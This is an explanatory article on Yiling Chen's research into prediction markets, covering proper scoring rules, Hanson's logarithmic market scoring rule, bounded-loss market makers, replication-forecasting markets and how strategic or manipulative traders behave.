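# Yiling Chen's research on prediction markets and forecasting mechanisms

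## What a prediction market does and how to pay for a forecast

Yiling Chen, a computer scientist at Harvard University, studies how to pay people so that they reveal what they know about uncertain events. Much of this work concerns prediction markets, where people trade contracts whose payout depends on a future event and whose price serves as a forecast. People have used such markets to forecast elections, flu outbreaks and, with Chen's help, whether published scientific findings can be replicated.

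Chen came to the subject from economics, with degrees from Renmin University and Tsinghua University in Beijing. She received a doctorate in information sciences and technology from Pennsylvania State University in 2005, then took a postdoctoral post at Yahoo! Research. David Pennock, a computer scientist there who also worked on prediction market design, became a regular co-author. Chen moved to Harvard in 2008 and belongs to EconCS, its group for economics and computer science. Her staff page at Harvard's engineering school (SEAS), *Yiling Chen*, lists her as Gordon McKay Professor of Computer Science.

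Several of Chen's papers in Harvard's DASH repository (*Chen, Yiling*) present designs for automated market makers, which are programs that always quote a price and trade with anyone. Others are about whether traders who think ahead will be honest, or how to run a market with too many possible outcomes to list one by one. Some cover decision markets, which forecast the result of each possible action before someone picks one. Outside forecasting, Chen has written on paid online piecework, such as transcription and image labelling, and on dividing a good fairly among people who might lie about what they want.

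### Contracts, prices and empty markets

The basic contract pays $1 if a stated outcome happens and nothing otherwise. *Designing Markets for Prediction* (Chen and Pennock, 2010) gives the example of a contract on whether the United States would confirm a case of avian flu by a certain date. If the contract trades at 40 cents, a trader who thinks the chance is 55% expects it to pay 55 cents on average, a gain of 15 cents from buying, while a trader who thinks the chance is 30% expects to gain by selling. Buyers push the price up and sellers push it down until the two sides balance, so an onlooker can read 40 cents as a 40% chance.

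Reading the market price as a probability is approximate. It assumes traders are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about the expected amount of money. It also gives more weight to people who can bet more, so a rich trader moves the price further than an equally well-informed poor one.

Most exchanges, from stock markets to the Iowa Electronic Markets on elections, use an order book, which is a list of traders' offers to buy and sell that the exchange matches. This works well when there are many traders. When only thirty people are interested in a question, a trader with new information may find nobody to trade with. She can post an offer and wait, but this gives away her information. If the last trade was at 40 cents and she bids 60, others can guess that someone has heard news and raise their own prices before she has bought any contracts.

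Order books also have a deeper problem that more traders would not solve. In an order book, one trader's gain is another's loss. Suppose Ann offers to buy at 60 cents from Ben, who had put the chance at 50%. If Ann is rational and trades only for profit, her offer is evidence that the contract is worth more than 60 cents, so Ben should revise his opinion and decline. If Ben accepts, Ann should be just as suspicious. Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey developed this reasoning into the no-trade theorem in 1982. They proved that rational traders who start with the same beliefs and know each other to be rational will not trade on private information alone.

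People do trade on exchanges, and election markets have often forecast well. A standard explanation, from Albert Kyle's 1985 model of financial markets, is that some people trade for reasons unrelated to information, and informed traders profit from their losses. A sponsor with an obscure question cannot count on attracting such people, but can instead fund a market maker that loses money. Chen and Pennock point out that this gives traders a reason to take part even when all of them are rational, and that a sponsor who wants information may be content to pay for it. The sponsor then needs a form of payment that rewards honest forecasts.

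### Paying one forecaster

Paying a single expert $10 times the probability she gave to the actual outcome is a natural idea, but it rewards her for exaggerating. If she believes an event has an 80% chance and reports *r*, she expects 8*r* + 2(1 − *r*) = 2 + 6*r* dollars, which is largest at *r* = 100%.

A proper scoring rule is a payment formula under which experts get the highest expected payment by reporting their true probability. Wang and Yu (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules from Contracts to Markets*, write the condition as S(*p*, *p*) ≥ S(*p̂*, *p*), where S(*p̂*, *p*) is the expected payment to someone who believes *p* and reports *p̂*. The rule is strictly proper if every false report gives a strictly lower expected payment. The best-known example is the logarithmic rule, which pays *a* + *b* log *r*, where *r* is the probability the expert gave to the outcome that occurred and the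 sponsor chooses *a* and *b*.

With *a* = $30, *b* = $10 and natural logarithms, an expert who believes 80% faces these choices:

| Report | Payment if it happens | Payment if it does not | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $24.89 | $20.84 | $24.08 |
| 80% | $27.77 | $13.91 | $25.00 |
| 95% | $29.49 | $0.04 | $23.60 |

The bold report of 95% earns $1.72 more than the honest one if the event happens and nearly $14 less if it does not, so at four-to-one odds it earns less on average. The cautious report of 60% also earns less on average, because it gives up too much in the likelier case. The general proof is that the expected payment, 30 + 10[*p* ln *r* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *r*)], has zero slope in *r* only where *p*/*r* = (1 − *p*)/(1 − *r*), which means *r* = *p*.

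The expected cost of a false report is *b* times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another: *p* ln(*p*/*p̂*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *p̂*)). In this example, the cost is 92 cents for a report of 60%, $1.40 for 95%, and barely more than one cent for 78%. So the rule makes honesty optimal but pays almost nothing for the last bit of precision, and a sponsor who wants the expert to do careful work needs a large *b*. Honesty also depends on risk-neutrality, since an expert who dislikes risk will shade her report towards 50%, where the two payments are closer together.

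### Hanson's market scoring rule

Paying ten experts this way costs about ten times as much as paying one, even though they mostly provide the same information. The economist Robin Hanson solved this problem with the market scoring rule, in which all traders work on one shared forecast and each is paid only for the change they make to it.

The sponsor opens with a first forecast, say 50%. Any trader may replace the current forecast with a new one. In return the trader agrees to receive, once the outcome is known, the score of the new forecast minus the score of the one it replaced. If the difference is negative, the trader pays. Suppose Ann moves the forecast to 70%, Ben takes it down to 60%, and Cara raises it to 80%, after which nobody wants to change it. With the logarithmic rule and *b* = $10 again:

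| Trader | Change | If it happens | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 50% to 70% | +$3.36 | −$5.11 |
| Ben | 70% to 60% | −$1.54 | +$2.88 |
| Cara | 60% to 80% | +$2.88 | −$6.93 |
| All together | 50% to 80% | +$4.70 | −$9.16 |

The bottom row depends only on the first and last forecasts. Let *s*₀ be the score of the sponsor's forecast and *s*₁, *s*₂, *s*₃ the scores of the next three. The traders together receive (*s*₁ − *s*₀) + (*s*₂ − *s*₁) + (*s*₃ − *s*₂), and everything cancels except *s*₃ − *s*₀. For example, the score of Ann's 70% forecast is added to her payment and subtracted from Ben's. The sponsor therefore pays for the total improvement from first forecast to last, however many people contributed to it, and collects money if the traders made the forecast worse. If 80% is the right probability, the sponsor's expected payment in this example is $1.93.

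Each trader faces the same problem as the expert. Cara can't change the score of Ben's 60%, so she does best by choosing the new forecast with the highest expected score, which under a proper rule is her true belief. If she believes 80%, moving the forecast there gains her 92 cents on average, the same amount the lone expert would have lost by reporting 60% instead of 80%. She can profit without a counterparty and without anyone else being foolish.

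Honest reporting is guaranteed to be the best strategy only for a trader who acts once. A trader who plans to come back may do better by misleading the others first. The sponsor's total payment is capped. The sponsor can also run the scheme by selling contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, at a price that changes over time, and this is the form traders usually see.

### Markets on whether findings replicate

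Hanson suggested in 1995 that scientists bet on disputed claims, and Chen joined a team that tried this in psychology. *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research* (Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues, 2015) describes the team's markets on 44 published studies that a large collaboration, the Reproducibility Project: Psychology, was about to repeat. The markets ran in two rounds of two weeks each, with 47 active traders in 2012 and 45 in 2014, all psychology researchers. Each trader started with $100. A contract paid $1 if the repeat found a statistically significant effect in the original direction.

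The trades went through a market maker using the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR), which is Hanson's scheme with the logarithmic score. A trader who put $10 of the $100 starting money into one study could move its price from 50% to about 55%, and putting in all $100 would move it to 82%. Dreber and colleagues note that reading prices as probabilities is reasonably safe when traders start with equal funds and make fairly small bets.

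Of the 41 repeats that finished, 16 succeeded. The final price was on the right side of 50% for 29 of them, or 71%. The traders had stated their probabilities in a survey before trading began, and their average answer was right for 23 of 40, or 58%. Giving more weight to self-declared experts lowered the number of correct answers to 20.

Dreber and colleagues tested the market against a coin flip, and the market did better. Predicting that every replication would fail is a harder baseline to beat. It would have been right for 25 of the 41 studies, four fewer than the market, and the survey did slightly worse than that. Better evidence for the market is that its prices were more spread out, from 13% to 88% compared with 32% to 74% in the survey, and that higher prices went with successful replications (a correlation of 0.42).

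Three more replication projects followed, and the pooled accuracy stayed about the same. Viganola, Buckles and colleagues (2021) report in *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes in the Defense Advanced Research…* that markets were correct in 76 of 104 cases and surveys in 68 of 103.

Their own study, which Chen helped to design, went badly. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the research arm of the US military, was funding experiments that used an online game to study what makes groups willing to innovate. The team ran markets on 22 of the hypotheses. None of the experiments repeated an earlier one. A hypothesis counted as supported if the effect went in the predicted direction and the data were at least ten times as likely under it as under a stated alternative. Thirty-nine people traded, again with LMSR, after answering a survey that paid them according to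 a different proper scoring rule.

Six of the 22 hypotheses were supported. Final prices averaged 58%, and their correlation with the outcomes was 0.31, which could easily be due to chance in such a small sample (p = 0.17). The survey's correlation was 0.14. When treated as yes-or-no predictions, the final prices were right for 11 of the 22 hypotheses.

Viganola and colleagues suggest that people forecasting a new experiment lack a good predictor that people forecasting a replication can look up, namely the strength of the original statistical result. This explanation seems plausible, but the study could not settle it. Even if the true correlation had been 0.58, the average of the four earlier projects, a sample of 22 had only a 51% chance of detecting it at the strict threshold the team had chosen.

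When the team used the average price over the second half of trading instead of the final price, the correlation rose to 0.48 and the market's yes-or-no forecasts beat the survey's. This result comes from a secondary check, so it is only suggestive, but it is plausible because one late trade can distort the final price in a market with 39 traders.

A later project used market prices to choose which studies to repeat. Chen co-authored the paper, *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* (Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues, 2024). *Decision Markets Predict Replicability of Online Experiments* (Center for Open Science, 2024) reports that 162 social scientists traded on 41 online experiments, and the team then repeated the 12 with the highest prices, the 12 with the lowest and two drawn at random. Ten of the top 12 replicated (83%), as did four of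 the bottom 12 (33%). Comparing the top and bottom groups makes any forecast look better, because it leaves out the 17 studies in the middle, where the traders were least sure. The gap would still be useful to a funder deciding which findings to build on.

The most recent test, which did not involve Chen, had more modest results. Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026), in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, found a correlation of 0.43 between market prices and outcomes (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.69), compared with 0.26 for the survey. The markets predicted that 70% of the studies would replicate, and 57% did.

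Traders had overestimated the success rate before. In 2015 the average price was 55% and the success rate was 39%; in the DARPA markets the figures were 58% and 27%. The line that best fits outcomes to prices in the 2015 data has a slope of almost exactly 1 and lies 17 points below the line where the success rate equals the price. This suggests subtracting 17 points from every price, although the sample is too small to rule out a shift of zero. Given this record, a sponsor has more reason to trust a market's ranking of findings than the probability it gives for any one of them.

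DARPA also funded SCORE, the largest exercise of this kind, which assessed claims from 3,900 social science papers. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* names two teams that collected human judgements. One was Replication Markets, which included Chen, as the author list of *Replication Markets* (Liu, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) shows. The Population Association of America's summary, *Collection of Papers Reporting SCORE Outcomes* (2026), describes the human forecasts as reasonably accurate and reports that about half of the replication attempts succeeded.

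According to Wang and Yu, the programme asked forecasters about some 3,000 studies, only a small fraction of which would ever get a replication test. This created a new problem with payment, because a scoring rule needs an outcome to score each forecast against.

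## Setting up a market maker that can lose only a fixed sum

When a question will have a known answer, a sponsor can run Hanson's scheme as a market in $1 contracts. A formula sets the prices so that traders gain or lose the same amounts as they would under the scoring rule. Chen and Pennock (2007) argue in *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers* that this is the most natural version to program.

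### Charging for contracts

The market maker offers one contract for each possible outcome and counts how many of each the traders hold. A cost function C(*q*) turns those counts, *q*₁, *q*₂ and so on, into a sum of money. A trader whose purchase changes the counts from *q* to *q′* pays C(*q′*) − C(*q*). A sale lowers the counts, so the difference is negative and the trader receives money. The quoted price of a contract is the slope of C with respect to that contract's count, which is the cost per contract of a very small purchase. Once the outcome is known, the market maker pays $1 for each contract on the outcome that occurred.

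For LMSR, the cost function and the price of contract *i* are:

C(*q*) = *b* ln Σⱼ exp(*q*ⱼ/*b*)

*p*ᵢ = exp(*q*ᵢ/*b*) / Σⱼ exp(*q*ⱼ/*b*)

Both come from requiring that traders earn what they would have earned under the logarithmic score. If outcome *i* happens, traders as a group have received *q*ᵢ and paid C, so Chen and Pennock set *b* ln *p*ᵢ = *q*ᵢ − C. This gives *p*ᵢ = exp((*q*ᵢ − C)/*b*), and only the C above makes the prices add up to 1, as they must.

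In a market on a yes-or-no question with *b* = 100, both contracts cost 50 cents before anyone trades. A trader who puts the chance of yes at 80% buys until the price reaches 80 cents, which takes 100 ln 4 = 138.63 contracts. She pays 100 ln 5 − 100 ln 2 = $91.63, an average of 66 cents each, because the price rises as she buys. If the answer is yes, she collects $138.63, a gain of $47.00; otherwise she loses her $91.63. These amounts equal the difference in logarithmic score between a forecast of 80% and one of 50%, which is 100 ln(0.8/0.5) = 47.00 for yes and 100 ln(0.2/0.5) = −91.63 for no.

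The sponsor can lose at most C(0), which is *b* ln N for N outcomes. The sum inside the logarithm is at least as large as any one of its terms, so C(*q*) is never less than *q*ᵢ. If outcome *i* occurs, the market maker owes *q*ᵢ and has taken in C(*q*) − C(0), which is at least *q*ᵢ − C(0). With *b* = 100 and two outcomes, the most it can lose is $69.31, however many people trade. The loss approaches this limit only when traders become nearly certain of the right answer. If the answer is yes, the sponsor loses $47.00 when the final price of yes is 80 cents and $68.31 when it is 99 cents.

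This limit assumes that all contracts start at the same price. A sponsor who opens at 90% because the event seems likely could lose 100 ln 10 = $230.26 if it doesn't happen. Adding outcomes raises the limit slowly, because it grows with the logarithm of N. A market on which day of the year something will happen has 365 outcomes and a limit of $590. In *Automated Market Makers That Enable New Settings*, Othman and Sandholm (2012) mention a similar market at Carnegie Mellon University on when its new computer science buildings would open.

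### A dealer who dislikes risk

Chen and Pennock give a second description of the same market maker, which explains where the limit comes from. Imagine a dealer with a utility function *u*(*m*), which measures how much the dealer values having wealth *m*, and an opening probability πᵢ for each outcome. The dealer doesn't try to get richer. She accepts any trade at the price that leaves her expected utility exactly where it was. Her wealth if outcome *i* happens is C(*q*) − *q*ᵢ, so the cost function is the C that solves

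Σᵢ πᵢ *u*(C(*q*) − *q*ᵢ) = *k*

for some constant *k*. Each yes contract she sells makes her poorer if the answer is yes. If she dislikes risk, an extra dollar is worth more to her in that case, so she asks more for the next contract.

A dealer who is indifferent to risk has no reason to raise the price, so traders who knew the answer could keep buying at 50 cents without limit. Chen and Pennock prove that the loss is bounded, whatever the starting level of utility, if and only if the utility function meets at least one of two conditions. The first is that utility is undefined below some level of wealth, as with a logarithm, so the dealer's wealth can never fall below that level. The second is that utility is bounded above but not below. In that case, no gain in the other outcomes can make up for a large enough possible loss, and the dealer refuses the trade.

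They then match utility functions to scoring rules. The match covers a family that economists call HARA, in which the dealer's tolerance for risk changes in a straight line with wealth. Every member except the risk-neutral one corresponds to a proper scoring rule:

| Dealer's utility | Equivalent scoring rule, with equal opening prices |
|---|---|
| Negative exponential, −exp(−*m*/*b*) | Logarithmic, which gives LMSR |
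| Logarithmic, ln(*b* + *m*) | For two outcomes, *a* − *b*√((1 − *r*)/*r*), where *r* is the probability given to the actual outcome |
| Quadratic | Spherical, another standard rule |
| Linear (risk-neutral) | None, and the loss is unbounded |

In the first row, *b* is the dealer's tolerance for risk, so raising *b* in LMSR produces a dealer who moves the price less after each sale and can lose more. The logarithmic dealer can never lose more than *b*, even with a very large number of outcomes. LMSR's loss limit grows without bound as outcomes are added, so it can't be used for a question with infinitely many possible answers. Othman and Sandholm used this difference to design market makers with a fixed loss limit for continuous quantities, such as the place and time of an earthquake.

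### Choosing the liquidity

In practice the sponsor has to pick a value for *b*. On a yes-or-no question that opens at 50 cents, LMSR gives these results:

| *b* | Most the sponsor can lose | Price after someone spends $10 on yes | Gap between buying and selling one contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $6.93 | 82 cents | 2.5 cents |
| 100 | $69.31 | 55 cents | 0.25 cents |
| 1,000 | $693.15 | 50.5 cents | 0.025 cents |

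The middle row has the same liquidity as the psychology replication markets. With *b* = 10, one careless trader can badly distort the forecast, while even a well-informed trader with $10 barely changes it when *b* = 1,000. The last column matters if people can trade only whole contracts, because someone whose estimate falls inside the gap has no reason to trade and the price never reflects her information.

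Changing the cost function can't remove the conflict between liquidity and loss. Chen and Pennock measure liquidity as the number of contracts per unit of price movement, or 1 divided by the slope of the price. They prove that if two market makers have the same loss limit, neither can be at least as liquid as the other at every price. The proof assumes a smooth cost function that treats all outcomes alike. The argument can be seen on a graph of one contract's price against the number sold, starting from a price of 1/N. The most the market maker can lose is the area between this curve and the $1 line, because it loses the difference between $1 and the sale price on each contract that pays out. A market maker that was more liquid at every price would have a flatter curve, which would stay further below $1 and make this area larger.

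For the same maximum loss, LMSR provides more liquidity at prices between about 14 and 86 cents, and the logarithmic-utility market maker provides more outside that range. If each can lose at most $50, *b* is 72.13 for LMSR and 50 for the other. LMSR's liquidity is *b*/[*p*(1 − *p*)], and the other's is *b*/(2[*p*(1 − *p*)]^1.5). At a price of 50 cents, these are about 289 and 200. At 99 cents they are about 7,290 and 25,400, so moving the price by a tenth of a cent takes roughly 7 contracts in LMSR and 25 in the other. LMSR therefore suits questions whose outcomes are likely to stay uncertain, while the logarithmic-utility version is worth considering for rare events, where a small bet could otherwise turn a 1% forecast into a 2% one.

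LMSR also risks more money than necessary to guarantee a minimum level of liquidity. With *b* = 100 and two outcomes, its liquidity never falls below 400. Chen and Pennock's lower bound on the possible loss for that guarantee is $50, compared with $69.31 for LMSR. A market maker whose price rises in a straight line achieves this bound, but its price reaches $1 after only 200 contracts, after which nobody can gain by buying. LMSR can lose $19.31 more, but its prices can always move a little further.

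### Many outcomes and few contracts

A race among ten horses can finish in 3,628,800 orders, and a race among thirty in about 3 × 10³². Hardly anyone has an opinion about one exact order. People would rather bet that horse A will beat horse B, or that A will finish third, and a sponsor would like to combine all these bets into one consistent forecast.

LMSR can do this in principle. It prices "A beats B" by adding up exp(*q*/*b*) over all the orders in which A beats B and dividing by the same sum over all orders. Chen and four co-authors proved in 2008 that computing this price exactly is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to any puzzle whose solutions are quick to check. It is hard because the price is in effect a count of the orders that fit the bet, weighted by earlier bets. They proved the same for bets on finishing positions and, when there are many events to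 combine, for bets on two events together, such as a Democrat winning both Florida and Ohio.

Some questions have enough structure for LMSR to price them quickly, such as whether a team will win its game in a given round of a knockout tournament. Yahoo's Predictalot, a play-money market on the American college basketball tournament, estimated prices from random samples, which let people bet on almost any combination of the tournament's 2⁶³ possible results. But a sampled price can change between two requests even if nobody has traded, and traders can exploit the difference at the market maker's expense.

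In *Efficient Market Making via Convex Optimization, and a Connection to Online Learning*, Abernethy, Chen and Vaughan (2012) let the sponsor choose a manageable set of contracts, then built a market maker to fit. They started with conditions that any reasonable market maker should meet: splitting a purchase into parts doesn't change its total cost, contracts always have a definite price, buying never lowers the price, nobody can lock in a sure profit, and traders can move prices as close as they like to any consistent belief. They proved from these conditions that prices must come from a convex cost function, one that curves upward, and that the possible prices must be exactly the average payoffs the contracts could have under some assignment of probabilities to the outcomes.

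To build such a cost function, the sponsor picks a strictly convex function R(*x*) on that set of possible prices and defines

C(*q*) = max over *x* of [*x*·*q* − R(*x*)],

where *x*·*q* is the value of all outstanding contracts at prices *x*. The *x* that gives the maximum is the current price list. Mathematicians call C the convex conjugate, or dual, of R. LMSR is the case R(*x*) = *b* Σᵢ *x*ᵢ ln *x*ᵢ. In the earlier example, traders held 138.63 yes contracts and no others, so the program maximises 138.63*x* − 100[*x* ln *x* + (1 − *x*) ln(1 − *x*)]. The slope is zero where ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)) = 1.3863, which gives *x* = 0.80, the same price as before. The loss limit can be read off R as well: it is the largest value of R at any outcome's payoffs minus its smallest value over all possible prices. For LMSR that is 0 − (−*b* ln N), or *b* ln N again.

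For bets on finishing positions in the ten-horse race, there are 100 contracts, one for each horse and place. Their prices form a ten-by-ten grid in which every row and column adds up to $1, since each horse finishes somewhere and each place goes to one horse. Standard optimisation software can find the prices using those 20 sums and the rule that no price is negative, instead of working through all 3.6 million possible finishing orders. A bet that raises horse A's price for first place also lowers A's prices for other places and the other horses' prices for first. Separate markets for first, second and third place would waste information, because a bet in one wouldn't change the prices in the others.

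The method also works with infinitely many outcomes. Abernethy and colleagues give the example of a falling satellite, whose landing point has three coordinates, each between −1 and 1. Three contracts, each paying $1 plus the value of a different coordinate, are enough for a market with a fixed loss limit.

Bets of the form "A beats B" are harder, because describing the set of consistent prices is computationally intractable. Abernethy and colleagues suggest using a larger set that is easy to describe. For any two horses, the prices of "A beats B" and "B beats A" must add up to $1. For any three, the prices of "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A" must add up to at least $1. These rules are exact for up to four horses, but with more they can let through inconsistent prices, which allow a trader to make a sure profit. The sponsor's loss limit still doesn't change, because whoever made the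 prices inconsistent paid too much, and that money funds the profit of whoever corrects them. But if the set left out a price list that matches a possible outcome, and that outcome occurred, the sponsor's loss could be unlimited.

### Prices and learning from experts

The same mathematics appears in machine learning. In a standard problem, an algorithm assigns weights to N experts, observes each expert's loss, and adjusts the weights before the next round. Its regret is its total loss minus that of the best expert. An algorithm has "no regret" if its average regret per round shrinks to zero, even when an adversary chooses the losses. The well-known Weighted Majority method gives each expert a weight proportional to exp(−η*L*), where *L* is the expert's total loss so far and η is the learning rate.

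LMSR's prices are proportional to exp(*q*/*b*), the same form as the weights in the Weighted Majority learning algorithm. Chen and Vaughan (2010), in *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning*, showed that this resemblance holds in general. If outcomes are treated as experts and each purchase as a negative loss, LMSR's prices equal Weighted Majority's weights, with *b* = 1/η. Any cost-function market with bounded loss gives a learning algorithm whose regret after *T* rounds grows no faster than √*T*. Markets with convex cost functions correspond exactly to a broad class of algorithms called Follow the Regularized Leader, which pick the weights that minimize past loss plus a penalty for extreme weights, given by the function *R*.

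Weighted Majority's regret gives another way to understand the choice of *b*. With η = 1/*b*, the standard limit on that regret, η*T* + (ln N)/η, becomes *T*/*b* + *b* ln N, and the second term is LMSR's loss limit. A small *b* makes the weights change sharply after every round, while a large *b* makes them adjust slowly.

Chen and Vaughan suggest that the link helps explain why prediction markets forecast well. It explains how a market maker can combine trades sensibly. But the regret guarantee holds for any stream of trades, even one from people who know nothing, so accuracy still depends on traders having information and being willing to use it.

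### Letting liquidity grow with trading

In *A Practical Liquidity-Sensitive Automated Market Maker*, Othman, Sandholm and colleagues (2010) raised two practical objections to LMSR. The sponsor must choose *b* before knowing how much people will trade, and they call this choice "more art than science". Because *b* then stays fixed, a bet moves the price as much after a million dollars of trading as it did at the start. The sponsor should also expect to lose money, and they think this helps explain why most uses of LMSR have been games with virtual currency.

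Their design, developed with Pennock and Daniel Reeves, keeps LMSR's cost function but sets *b* to a small constant α times the total number of contracts outstanding. Suppose α = 0.05 and the sponsor starts the count at one contract on each of two outcomes. At first *b* is only 0.1, so even a tiny bet moves the price sharply, but the sponsor can lose at most C(1, 1) = $1.07. By the time the count reaches 1,000 on each side, *b* has risen to 100. Traders have then paid $1,068.25 for 999 contracts on each outcome. The market maker owes $999 whichever outcome occurs and keeps $69.25. LMSR would have collected $999 for the same contracts and made no profit.

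The profit comes from prices that add up to more than $1. With *n* outcomes, the prices add up to at most 1 + α*n* ln *n*, which here is about $1.07. When the two sides are balanced, yes and no each cost 53.5 cents, and a trader who thinks the chance of yes is between 46.5% and 53.5% has no reason to buy either. An onlooker can no longer read the price as a probability and learns less from a lack of trading.

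Othman and colleagues prove that some such sacrifice is unavoidable. If a complete set of contracts always costs $1, selling a thousand complete sets adds exactly $1,000 to the total cost but changes neither the prices nor how they respond to bets. So a market maker whose charges depend only on the contracts outstanding can't both respond to trading volume and keep its prices adding up to $1.

The design also sacrifices the subsidy. *An Improved Automated Market Maker* (2010), a blog post about it, points out that the design offers the first traders little reward, while Hanson's version pays them. In the example above, all traders together can win at most $1.07. The sponsor of an obscure question therefore faces the no-trade problem again.

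Later designs made a different sacrifice. In the 2010 version, the gap between buying and selling prices never shrinks below a fixed size. Othman and Sandholm removed that minimum by starting with the dealer with logarithmic utility, charging a fee that falls as trading grows, and adding the fees to the dealer's wealth so that she can take more risk. The loss stays bounded and the gap shrinks towards zero. But Abernethy, Frongillo and colleagues (2014), in *A General Volume-Parameterized Market Making Framework*, showed that buying a contract in this design can lower its price.

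They also proved that no market maker that offers at least two contracts and sets prices only from the history of trades can have all five of these properties: bounded loss, no sure profits for traders, prices that never fall when someone buys, liquidity that grows with trading, and a gap that shrinks to zero. LMSR lacks only growing liquidity, which is probably the easiest property to give up for a sponsor with a fixed budget and a question that few people follow. Dividing the budget by ln N gives the largest *b* that sponsor can afford. An operator who expects heavy trading and needs to cover costs has better reason to choose one of the adaptive designs.

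## Checking whether traders have reason to reveal what they know

A market scoring rule guarantees that honesty pays best only for a single trade. A trader who can return may therefore hide what she knows, or bluff by trading against her own information to mislead others and profit from their mistakes. *Gaming Prediction Markets* (Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2010) analysed LMSR as a game between traders who take turns. Each trader has a private signal, a piece of information about the event that nobody else has. The team looked for equilibria, sets of strategies from which no trader gains by departing alone, given beliefs updated by Bayes' rule. They found that whether honesty is an equilibrium depends on how the traders' signals are related.

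### When traders rush and when they wait

Suppose an event has even odds, and Alice and Bob each hold a clue that is right 80% of the time. Their signals are independent given the outcome, meaning that once the true answer is fixed, whether Alice's clue is right does not affect the chance that Bob's is. Chen and colleagues give the example of a market on whether a factory used good materials, where each customer knows whether their own purchase broke within a month.

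With *b* = 100, the first trader moves the price from 50 cents to 80 or 20 and expects to earn $19.27. If the two traders' clues agree, which happens 68% of the time, the second trader moves the price further, to 94 or 6 cents. If the clues disagree, the second trader moves it back to 50. The second trader expects to earn only $12.65, so both want to go first.

Lying doesn't help Alice here, even if she can trade again after Bob. Suppose her clue points to yes, but she moves the price to 20 cents and Bob believes her. She expects to lose $63.90 on that trade and to win back only $56.04 by correcting the price after Bob's turn. She would have earned $19.27 by trading honestly.

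In the general proof, everyone is honest on their last turn, so the final price reflects both signals and the traders' combined expected profit is fixed. Alice therefore maximizes her own profit by minimizing Bob's. Because the two signals tend to agree, revealing hers also makes his easier to guess, and his profit is lowest when she reveals everything. Chen and colleagues prove that immediate honesty is the only equilibrium for any finite number of traders and turns, provided every signal is informative.

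The incentives reverse when the signals are independent and jointly determine the outcome, as votes do in an election. Suppose Alice and Bob each see one fair coin, the event is "both heads", and the price starts at 25 cents. Alice can trade both before and after Bob. If she reveals her coin at once, she moves the price to 50 cents for heads or to zero for tails, and earns $21.58 on average. Bob then knows both coins and earns $34.66 on average. If Alice waits, and Bob knows that she is waiting, Bob averages $21.58 and Alice averages $34.66.

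| | Two 80% clues | Two coins |
|---|---|---|
| Expected profit of the first to reveal | $19.27 | $21.58 |
| Expected profit of the second | $12.65 | $34.66 |
| Both together | $31.92 | $56.23 |

The clues are substitutes because together they are worth less than twice what one is worth alone. The coins are worth more together than the sum of their separate values, which makes them complements, and most of the reward goes to whoever supplies the last piece of information.

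Alice could also bluff by betting as if she had heads when she has tails. If Bob believed her and had heads himself, he would push the price towards $1 and she could sell at a large profit, so Bob can't assume her first trade is honest. Chen and colleagues solved a simplified game in which Alice's first trade must be either honest or a bluff that she has heads. With fair coins, she bluffs a third of the time when she has tails. Bob allows for this by moving the price only to 75 cents when he has heads.

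They left open what happens when Alice can choose any first price. Gao, Zhang and Chen, in *What You Jointly Know Determines How You Act* (2013), proved that if the traders' signals are independent, she reveals nothing on her first turn in any equilibrium. With more traders, ranked by when they last get to trade, each one holds back until the trader ranked before her has finished. In the worst of these equilibria, nobody reveals anything until their last turn.

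The proof assumes that a signal always adds information, whatever the other traders know. The coin game does not meet this condition, because one tails determines the outcome, but a direct calculation gives the same answer. If Bob responds to a first price of *r* by moving to 3*r*/(1 + 2*r*) with heads and to zero with tails, Alice's expected profit is highest at *r* = 0.25, the price she started with.

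When the market has a fixed last turn, the final price contains everything the traders know, so a sponsor who needs only a closing forecast loses little from the delay. A sponsor who wants to act on the price halfway through may learn almost nothing from it. Chen and colleagues prove that if trading can always continue for another turn, no equilibrium reveals all the information in a finite number of trades. In many real questions, traders' information is partly overlapping and partly complementary. Gao and colleagues found that honesty can be an equilibrium in some of these mixed cases, but they have no general rule for when it is.

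### Making late trades worth less

Chen and colleagues proposed a discounted scoring rule to discourage waiting. The sponsor chooses a number δ between 0 and 1 and multiplies all gains and losses by δ in the second round, δ² in the third, and so on. In the coin game with δ = 0.5, waiting earns Alice $17.33 instead of $34.66, so she does better by revealing her coin at once, which earns her $21.58.

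This doesn't rule out bluffing. They prove that when two traders with independent signals alternate indefinitely, the price in any equilibrium approaches the full-information forecast exponentially fast, as measured by the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence between price and forecast. The speed depends on δ and on how strongly the signals complement each other.

Discounting makes the market pay little for late news. With δ = 0.9, a trader in round 21 receives 12 cents for every dollar that ordinary LMSR would pay. The model doesn't capture this drawback because all traders get their signals at the start, but the rule is a poor fit for a question on which important news will arrive near the end. Discounting also shrinks late traders' losses, which makes it cheaper to distort the closing price. This matters when someone stands to gain from a decision based on that price.

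### Traders who gain from the decision

In *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives*, Chen, Gao and colleagues consider a flu market that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses to decide how many vaccines to buy. A vaccine maker may know something useful about the coming season, but it sells more if the market predicts a bad one. In their model the company trades once, another trader follows, and the agency acts on the final price.

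With the 80% clues from earlier, and with everyone aware of the company's interest, an honest company whose clue points to a mild season would move the price from 50 to 20 cents. Moving it to 80 cents instead, to fake the opposite clue, lowers its expected trading profit by $83.18. If fooling the other trader would bring in less than that from vaccine sales, the company has no reason to lie.

If a successful lie is worth $100, a price of 80 cents no longer shows which clue the company has. But a company with the severe clue, which is evidence of a bad season, can push the price to 84 cents. This costs it only 56 cents, but would cost a company with the mild clue just over $100, more than the lie is worth. The other trader can therefore believe the signal, combine it with his own clue and correct the exaggerated price. Chen and colleagues compare this to Michael Spence's model of the job market,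 in which able workers take costly education to show employers that they are able.

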